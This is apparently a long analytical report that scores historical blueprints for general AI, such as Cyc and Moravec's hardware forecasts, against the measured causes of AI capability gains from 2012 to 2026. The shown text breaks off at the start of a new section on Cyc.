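# How well published blueprints for general AI predicted where progress came from

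## What a blueprint for general AI is and how it can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, unlike a program that only plays chess or only sorts mail. Researchers have published plans for building it since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the event that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", asked for ten people and two months, in the hope of a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that the plan would have looked reliable at the time but was wildly wrong. Later plans were usually more detailed, and many took a position on where progress would come from, a question that events have since largely answered.

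Two of these plans show how much the answers differed. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to spend a decade building a large store of facts and rules of thumb about the everyday world, entered by people. They had concluded from decades of work on machine learning and language understanding that such programs have difficulty "scaling up" because they lack real-world knowledge. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued instead that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster machines. Part of his evidence came from programs that read printed letters. At the end of the 1980s, on computers that executed about 10 million instructions per second, the good ones relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million instructions per second, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces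 from examples, and the best programs of the late 1990s learned everything that way.

Lenat's group thought the missing ingredient was knowledge, and that learning would come after it. Moravec thought it was computing speed, and that learning would take over from hand-coding as speed grew. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls a conflicting view from John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, who thought the computers of the early 1970s were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs (jokingly, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins").

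### The terms

The term AGI is newer than some of the plans. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Gubrud had already used it. Other authors wrote of "human-level AI" or just "intelligent machines", and the goal differs with the wording. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) requires at least human level in every cognitive domain. Expert surveys often use a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, one of several competing definitions reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tests ten areas of ability; on that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%.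 A machine could meet one of these definitions years before another, so it is only fair to judge each author by the definition that author used.

In this report, a blueprint is any published proposal for how to reach general AI. It may be an architecture proposal, which names the parts of a generally intelligent system (such as a memory, a planner and a language module) and explains how they work together. It may also be a roadmap, which lists milestones or research steps, often in an expected order. Many blueprints combine the two. For example, *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the company GoodAI, divides its roadmap into an architecture part, covering the system's design and built-in skills, and a curriculum part, covering the skills the system should learn.

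Symbolic AI, the dominant approach around 1980, reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols that a person can read. SHRDLU, a well-known program of the early 1970s, had a vocabulary that included "red", "block" and "pick up", and could respond sensibly to an order to pick up a big red block. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units without such labels, and its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between them. Training sets these strengths, so nobody has to choose them one by one. The program processes an example, measures how far its output was from the desired one, changes the strengths slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

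Developers train today's leading systems in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text or other raw data, for example the next word of a sentence. In post-training, developers adjust the network using people's judgements of its answers or rewards for completing tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error from rewards. For example, it might attempt the same mathematics problem many times and receive a reward for each correct answer.

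Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, and inference compute is the number the finished system uses while answering or acting. Older authors usually gave a speed instead. Moravec's 1998 estimate for matching the human brain was 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, a machine of that speed would execute roughly 3 × 10²¹ instructions. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but a more serious mistake is to confuse the speed needed to run a mind in real time with the total computation needed to produce one.

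### Five questions and five verdicts

Armstrong and colleagues class proposals of this kind as plans, by which they mean conditional predictions: if someone carries out the plan, it will reach its goal. One of their examples is the claim that people can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. If blueprints contained nothing else, a reader could score only the ones that somebody had carried out. But authors who want others to adopt a plan tend to add why rival routes will stall, what will come first and how long it will take. Those claims are open to checking even if nobody ever finished the machine. Five questions cover most of them:

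1. Did the author name the real source of progress?
2. Did abilities arrive in the order the author expected?
3. Was the estimate of the resources, such as computing power, money or labour, about right?
4. Was the date right?
5. Did the proposed parts survive in the leading systems?

This report compares each blueprint's account of where progress would come from with the measured record of what drove gains in AI ability from 2012 to 2026. The question about resources is a loose version of Levin and Maas's requirement that any usable roadmap estimate how performance grows with training time, data and compute. A proposed part survives if the leading systems contain something that does the proposed job in roughly the proposed way. This test needs to be fairly strict because almost any computer system has something one could call a memory, so proposing "a memory" deserves little credit.

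Each question gets one of five verdicts: right, partly right, wrong, not yet decided, or made no claim. "Partly right" means that one main element of a claim held and another failed. "Not yet decided" means that the deadline has not passed, or that the prediction depended on a condition nobody met. For example, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) predicted that AI systems would still be far from general intelligence after twenty years, which remains undecided unless AGI arrives before 2039. "Made no claim" counts as neither a fault nor a success, since an author who gave no date cannot have got it wrong but has not shown any foresight about dates either.

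The rules are fixed beforehand because people who score old forecasts disagree badly. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. Of their 531 assessments, 42% came out as true or weakly true. A review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 correct out of 108. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, looked at long-range predictions by three science fiction writers, found that Isaac Asimov got about half right and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%, and called the overall record fine. The blogger Dan Luu thinks the record of futurists is quite bad (summarised in *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*). Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, so the scorers in that project also graded each prediction's difficulty, from things everyone already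 knew up to things for which no trend existed. Any verdict should be read with difficulty in mind, because a correct prediction counts for more where the experts of the day thought otherwise.

Two practices from Armstrong and colleagues also help. The scorer should judge only what the author wrote at the time and ignore later clarifications. When an author only implied a claim, the scorer should look for the most reasonable version that could turn out false, without exaggerating it to make the author look foolish or weakening it to be kind.

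### An invented example

A hypothetical paper from 1990 proposes training a large neural network to predict each next word in the contents of a national library, and attaching a grammar written by linguists to correct its sentences. The paper predicts that $1 million of computing will produce a machine with the general abilities of an educated adult by 2005, and it lists no intermediate milestones.

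| Question | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Predicting text became the first and largest stage of training | Right |
| Order of abilities | The author gave none | Made no claim |
| Resources | Levin and Maas cite an estimate of $12 million for the computing that trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model well short of human level | Wrong |
| Date | In 2019 the *20-Year Community Roadmap* still counted no systems with general intelligence | Wrong |
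| Survival of parts | The trained network survived; the hand-written grammar did not | Partly right |

In 2005 this author would have looked like a crank. A funder who believed the paper would have lost the money, but a patient student who used it to decide what to study would have done very well. That difference is a good reason not to combine the five verdicts into one grade.

The verdicts are also not independent of each other, so counting the errors about resources and the date separately would count the same mistake twice. A dollar bought far more computing in 2020 than in 1990, so the error about resources is much larger than twelvefold when measured in computing. It probably caused the error about the date, because someone who thinks the job needs little computing will expect it to be finished soon.

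### Which blueprints, and the trouble with unfunded ones

Roadmaps in the strict sense are scarce. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, knew of only two maps or roadmaps for human-level AI. The wide definition of a blueprint helps by admitting more cases. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people made diverse claims about what drives AI progress but rarely in enough detail for anyone to evaluate them. A case therefore qualifies only if its claims were specific enough to be proven wrong.

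Nine cases pass that filter, and they were also influential and represent rival views. All date from the 1980s to 2019. The cut-off is 2019 because in 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3 and measurements of how language models improve with scale, and anyone writing a roadmap after that could already see part of where progress came from.

This report examines nine well-known cases. Cyc, from Lenat's group, represents knowledge written down by hand. Soar, OpenCog and a roadmap from a 2009 workshop represent cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories and processes that should support all of a mind's tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to start from simple robots. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast from computer hardware. Other groups planned to copy the brain. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and DeepMind's early plan form one case. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a program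 that would improve its own code, and the economist Robin Hanson disputed this. The last two cases are a group of roadmaps from 2015 to 2019 and the argument some researchers made before 2020 for simply making learning systems bigger. The cases are not a random sample, and hindsight affects the choice.

Several of these designs are hard to score because they never had much funding. A plan predicts what will happen if someone carries it out, so if nobody does, the machine's absence does not make the prediction false. In 1974, for example, Moravec put the brain's power at about a trillion operations per second and reckoned that a million of the new single-chip computers, wired together, might reach it. Moravec expected this to take about ten years and a few billion dollars with "an Apollo scale effort". By the end of the decade it was clear that no such project was coming. No machine of that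 kind appeared in 1984, but the forecast date should be scored as undecided because the project was never funded.

The resource estimate, however, can be checked without carrying out the project. By the late 1990s, Moravec had raised his own figure for the brain a hundredfold, to 100 trillion operations per second. By that figure, the Apollo-sized machine would have been far too small.

Some unfunded designs never got a fair trial, but money might not have helped others. Levin and Maas argue that money speeds up research only once people have split the problem into parts that many teams can work on at the same time. If the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the sub-problems were. They think something similar happened in AI when DARPA, the US military's research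 agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a funder who stayed away missed a good idea or saw that it was not ready.

The claims in a blueprint can be scored separately, even if the project was never fully funded. Calling a blueprint wrong about the source of progress means that progress came from somewhere else, and the design might still have worked with more money. Claims about rival approaches don't depend on the project's own funding. For example, Lenat's group held that learning programs would struggle to scale without a large base of knowledge, and other people's learning programs can test that whatever happened to Cyc. Parts of the proposed design may also appear in systems that others funded. The claims that remain undecided are mostly dates, along with any cost estimates that only the full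 project could have tested.

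## What drove AI capability gains from 2012 to 2026

In 2012, neural networks began to win contests that hand-designed programs had dominated. For most years since, it is fairly clear what researchers changed and that the changes helped. It is much less clear how much computing power, methods and data each contributed, and published estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of more than twenty.

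### Graphics chips and labelled images

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The general design of such networks dated from the 1980s, and much of what Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton added was scale. They trained AlexNet for about six days on 1.2 million pictures that people had labelled, using two graphics chips made for video games, which can do many simple calculations at once.

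Methods also improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, a halving about every 15 months. A later estimate, one of the inputs to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that the computation required halves every 9 months. Its 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, so the two figures don't really conflict.

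### The transformer and pretraining on text

Until 2017 the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Each step has to wait for the one before it, and a detail from the first sentence must survive hundreds of updates to be of use later. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which removes both problems. It works like this:

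1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers that also reflects its position.
2. From each token's list, the network computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value.
3. It multiplies a token's query with the key of every token up to that point. This gives a score for each pair, and the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
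4. It averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the token's own list. This step is called attention. In "The keys to the old cabinet", it lets the list for "cabinet" take in information from "keys", so that "were" becomes a likelier next word than "was".
5. A small ordinary network then processes each list separately. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, often dozens of times, with different connection strengths each time.
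6. The last list yields a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed.

Because the whole training text is known in advance, the chips can process every position in a passage at once. Pretraining also needs no human labels, since the next word of any text is the label. AlexNet required 1.2 million pictures labeled by people, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens of text without such labeling.

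*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% correct to about 69%.

A developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a bigger network and more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of connection strengths (parameters) and D is the number of tokens of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2020, OpenAI's measurements implied that a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind repeated the measurements in 2022 and found that both should grow about tenfold. To test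 this, it trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, an older version of the same exam. OpenAI's estimate was wrong partly because it was based on small models.

### Human feedback

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) addressed this in three stages. First, people wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the second network rated highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original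 GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

That is a big gain in usefulness but not a hundredfold saving in compute, because the small model did not acquire the large one's knowledge. Gundlach and colleagues do not count this kind of training, since it changes what a model is good for without making pretraining more efficient. A blueprint therefore deserves some credit beyond what efficiency figures show if its author expected people to shape a system's behavior by judging it.

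### Reasoning models and agents

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers call reasoning models. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference compute.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, measured the gains from reasoning models in terms of pretraining compute. Ho and Berg plotted the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute and estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, although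 the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute. Mathematics scores improved a lot, while creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved.

The gains continued in later models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 two years later. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

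In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the gains from better reasoning from the gains from more time to reason. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. He first estimated how much better the new model was when both wrote answers of the same length, then credited the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

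| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer answers. But even with extended thinking switched off, the new model wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord corrects for this by attributing more of the gain to longer answers, which seems right. That doesn't mean reinforcement learning contributed little, because, as Ord also says, it taught the model to make use of answers up to 30 times as long. Most of the gain comes through longer answers, but much of the extra length would have been wasted without that training.

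Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that larger tasks take a model more computation for the same reason that they take a person more hours. Rising costs for larger tasks are therefore not by themselves evidence that a model's performance comes from using extra computation. By this argument, the more useful measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge.

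In a more direct test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models from three successive generations far more tokens than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though this figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A larger increase added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The extra tokens added only about 0.3 points on real software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical conversations (HealthBench). Newer models solved more problems than older ones when all had the same large budget, so bigger budgets can't fully explain the progress between generations.

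Developers also connected models to tools such as search engines and let them work as agents, which take an action, read the result and choose the next action. The measured gain from tools alone is modest. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a little over 3 points more than without them, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading models' total gain on that exam at 30 points in one year.

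Exams are a poor measure of the value of tools, which matter more in tasks like repairing a program, where an agent can hardly succeed without running it. The evaluator METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that this length began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning models had just appeared, so the faster growth came from both tools and reinforcement learning, in unknown proportions.

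### Dividing the credit

Compute is the easiest driver to measure. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for compute, and puts growth at 2.5 times a year for training dataset size and between 2 and 6 times a year for training efficiency.

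Efficiency here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a 2020 method needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to score 60% on some test, and a 2022 method needs 2 × 10²². The newer method has a compute efficiency gain of 4. A developer who spends the full 8 × 10²² FLOP on the newer method gets a result that the older one would have needed 32 × 10²² FLOP to reach, and researchers call this larger figure the effective compute.

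The example assumes that the gain is 4 at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the effects were small. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of them gives 3.4, but the group measured a gain of only 1.3 when it reverted all four at once.

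The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage quadrupled while compute grew thirtyfold. Extrapolating this trend to 2 × 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. The move to the transformer contributes a factor of 846, and rebalancing model size against data contributes a factor of nearly 10. Because gains multiply, shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 91% of the total. For the period up to 2023, the group could explain a gain of 6,930 times, and attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose value grows with scale.

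If this is right, much of the progress that people had credited to a steady flow of new ideas came from growth in compute, which kept increasing the value of two old ones. It also means that a good idea can look unimpressive until enough compute is available. A mid-1990s workstation doing 100 million operations per second would have needed about four months to carry out 10¹⁵ of them. Someone who had invented the transformer then would have seen perhaps a sixfold saving in compute after that wait, with little sign that the saving would grow as compute did.

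The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers more than five orders of magnitude and scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Even 2 × 10²³ FLOP is well short of the largest training runs, which now probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

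Gundlach's group also ran no experiments on data, which may be a large omission. Ho thinks better data explains much of the measured gain in efficiency, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. Millidge points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and that they pay human experts a great deal to write more. A small experiment from September 2026 supports this view. It trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute efficiency gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes over the same period.

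Taken together, these results suggest that the transformer was the big change in method and that data contributed more than the later refinements. The results conflict less than they appear to. The 2019 recipe in the data experiment was already a transformer (GPT-2), so the comparison began after the largest change in Gundlach's account. Gundlach's group measured how well models predict text from a fixed source, which is a poor way to detect the value of a better source. The data experiment scored models on fairly easy exam questions, and small models probably benefit more from careful data selection than large ones.

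Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), but stresses having no experience training such models. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the rebalancing, account for less than a 10-fold gain. As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests this reduction might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data, but the last three are guesses that happen to give the right total.

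Mertens and colleagues give compute the most credit, estimating that it explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the leading models. They estimate that methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of only 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Their figure for the leading models is probably too high. In their data, the top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold in under two and a half years, while Epoch AI's trend implies about a 50-fold increase. The best early model in their sample was Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released the far stronger GPT-4. The sample also leaves out reasoning models.

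Their results for smaller models are quite different. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and Microsoft appeared to use compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, so this apparent efficiency may be the same effect Millidge describes.

None of these studies gives a reliable rate for overall progress. Ho's best guess is that all software improvements, including post-training, reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of 60 by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Gundlach's results imply a factor of about 2.2.

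The contribution of post-training is the least certain, because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate rests largely on slopes from a published OpenAI chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers, and that better training recipes have probably improved the slope since. The largest open study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and fitted S-shaped curves, in which the gains from any one recipe eventually level off.

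There is better evidence that the success of post-training depends on earlier training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best score developers can reach after post-training rises steadily with pretraining compute. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models could perform every skill reliably but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning could fail to improve them because there was no success to reward. After a modest amount of training on combined tasks, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

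Still, pretraining alone no longer determines how fast AI improves. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

### The causes, ranked

The ranking below covers 2012 to 2026 as a whole. First place is fairly secure, but second and third could be the other way around.

1. **More training compute.** It grew about 10,000 times after 2020 alone, and the transformer's advantage over older networks seems to depend on it.
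2. **The transformer, and the rebalancing of model size against data.** Their combined gain may run to thousands of times at large scale, but most of that figure is extrapolation.
3. **More and better data.** Pretraining on unlabelled text made the growth in compute usable, and better selection of text then gave about 12 times at small scale.
4. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, together with more inference compute.** The first reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more pretraining compute. Since late 2024 this has probably been the largest single cause, at least in mathematics and programming.
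5. **Many small refinements to the learning method.** They probably add up to less than 10 times.

Human feedback and tool use are not ranked here because they mainly made models usable for new kinds of work, which compute efficiency does not measure. AI systems that do AI research may also have contributed by 2026, but these studies do not measure how much.

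## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 because two of his earlier programs had stalled. The first, AM, started in the 1970s with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a rule to generalise any concept that has very few examples. It applied these repeatedly and arrived at prime numbers and other familiar ideas, but then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields before it stalled too. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge, although Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit. A program that knows little has nothing to connect a new idea to, so it learns slowly or not at all.

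Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had helped create expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. Many needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent at a narrow task, but they were brittle outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a rusty car with reddish spots, because none of its rules excluded that diagnosis.

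### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle is that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. Their best evidence was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading one kind of measurement, together with some basic chemistry, cut it to about 1.07 million, and rules for a second kind of measurement left exactly one. A machine with 43 million processors might have searched the original list just as fast, perhaps by 1995, but in 1965 it was easier to ask chemists for their rules and write them down.

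The Breadth Hypothesis, which deals with brittleness, is that an intelligent problem solver in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant field. A doctor with no good treatment for an infection might think of it as an invading army and try to contain it. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted they had less evidence for this idea, which is why they called it a hypothesis and not a principle. They also thought that AI already had all the reasoning methods it needed and that knowledge was therefore the only bottleneck.

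*When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) identifies two ways to supply the knowledge. Researchers could build a machine with an infant's instincts and a suitable body, and let it grow up in the real world. Or they could do what Lenat chose to do, and write down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper reporter assumes every reader knows.

### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Lenat and colleagues illustrated the missing knowledge with a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although neither sentence mentions it. Three general facts are enough to derive this. In simplified notation, where *x* is a person, *e* an event and *t* a time, they are:

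1. reactsTo(*x*, *e*, *t*) → awareOf(*x*, *e*, *t*). Anyone who reacts to an event is aware of it at that time.
2. awareOf(*x*, *e*, *t*) → aliveAt(*x*, *t*) and timeOf(*e*) ≤ *t*. Anyone who is aware of an event is alive, and the event has already happened.
3. aliveAt(*x*, *t*) → *t* < timeOf(deathOf(*x*)). Anyone who is alive has not yet died.

The program treats Wellington's sadness, at some unknown time *t*, as a reaction to Napoleon's death. The first fact implies that Wellington was aware of the death at *t*. The second implies that Wellington was alive at *t* and Napoleon was already dead. The third implies that *t* came before Wellington's death. Together, these give timeOf(deathOf(Napoleon)) ≤ *t* < timeOf(deathOf(Wellington)), so Napoleon died first.

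Even the first step depends on background knowledge. Readers accept that Wellington heard of Napoleon's death because both men were famous and bitter enemies. If Napoleon's barber had died on St Helena instead, readers would not expect Wellington to have heard.

Lenat's group expected this sort of reasoning to cure brittleness. Suppose a medical program contains the rule that if a doctor asks "Do you have *x*?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has *x*. The rule fails when patients lie, and programmers usually fixed this by listing all the embarrassing conditions people lie about. Cyc would instead look up asking and find that it is a kind of communication, which works only if the listener understands, the speaker wants to tell the truth and both remember correctly. Negating each condition gives a list of exceptions, including the lying patient, without a programmer having to think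 of them.

Real common sense has more exceptions than these examples suggest. A person's heart is usually not visible, for instance, but it is during heart surgery. Lenat's 1995 progress report explains that Cyc therefore treated most assertions as true by default and only within a stated context, and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion instead of calculating probabilities. By then the staff had also replaced the original format, in which each concept was a record with named slots, with a form of logic closer to the notation above. Slots had proved awkward for statements like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or for what one country believes another wants. With the more expressive language, however, Cyc was no longer guaranteed to find every conclusion that followed from its assertions.

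### The plan and its dates

The plan had three stages. First, people would enter a broad base of knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough to understand text, reading would become the faster way to add more. Finally, when it had learned what people already know, it would have to make its own discoveries.

The first stage began with an encyclopedia, but the staff cared more about the common sense its writers had left out than about the facts in it. In 1985 they planned to encode about 400 very different articles, including all the common sense a reader would need to follow them. A larger team would then copy and edit these encodings to produce the other 30,000 or so. At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated that the encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years. They proposed judging whether the plan was working by how many new common-sense entries each new article required.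 At the time it was dozens, and they guessed that this would fall to about one entry per ten articles after the first few thousand.

By 1987 the estimate for the first stage was under a million frames (records for single concepts), about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. The figure of a million came from several rough calculations that gave similar totals. For example, 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 concepts each make 900,000. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, had suggested that people store about four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives roughly the same number.

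The 1989 editorial gave the clearest date. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He expected that at roughly that point it would become more efficient to let the system learn mostly on its own, partly from online text. He wrote that this crossover was still scheduled for ten years after September 1984, and his tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in the editorial's title was "September 1, 1994".

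The crossover had not happened by September 1994. In 1995 Lenat reported that the project was "moving toward the transition point" and that hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years were very high. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described commercial uses, including a system at the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors find patients for clinical studies by asking questions in ordinary English. The system could show its reasoning for each patient it picked. The product was useful, but staff had to add new medical knowledge to it, which is how people had always extended expert systems.

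Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project ultimately produced about 30 million assertions, cost about $200 million and took about 2,000 person-years. It concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

Japan's government took a different approach to symbolic AI in the same years. Its Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) over a decade. The goal was computers that could understand language and solve problems by logic, and the project concentrated on parallel machines that could make huge numbers of logical inferences per second. The engineers built such machines, but ordinary processors improved so fast that hardly anyone needed them, and the promised conversational computers never appeared. Lenat and Feigenbaum had a good argument against relying on speed. A million people working on a cure for cancer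 would not find one in a fifth of a second, they argued, because each experiment takes months and its results determine the next one. However, they also applied this argument to neural networks on parallel hardware, and they were badly wrong about those.

### Knowledge without the writing

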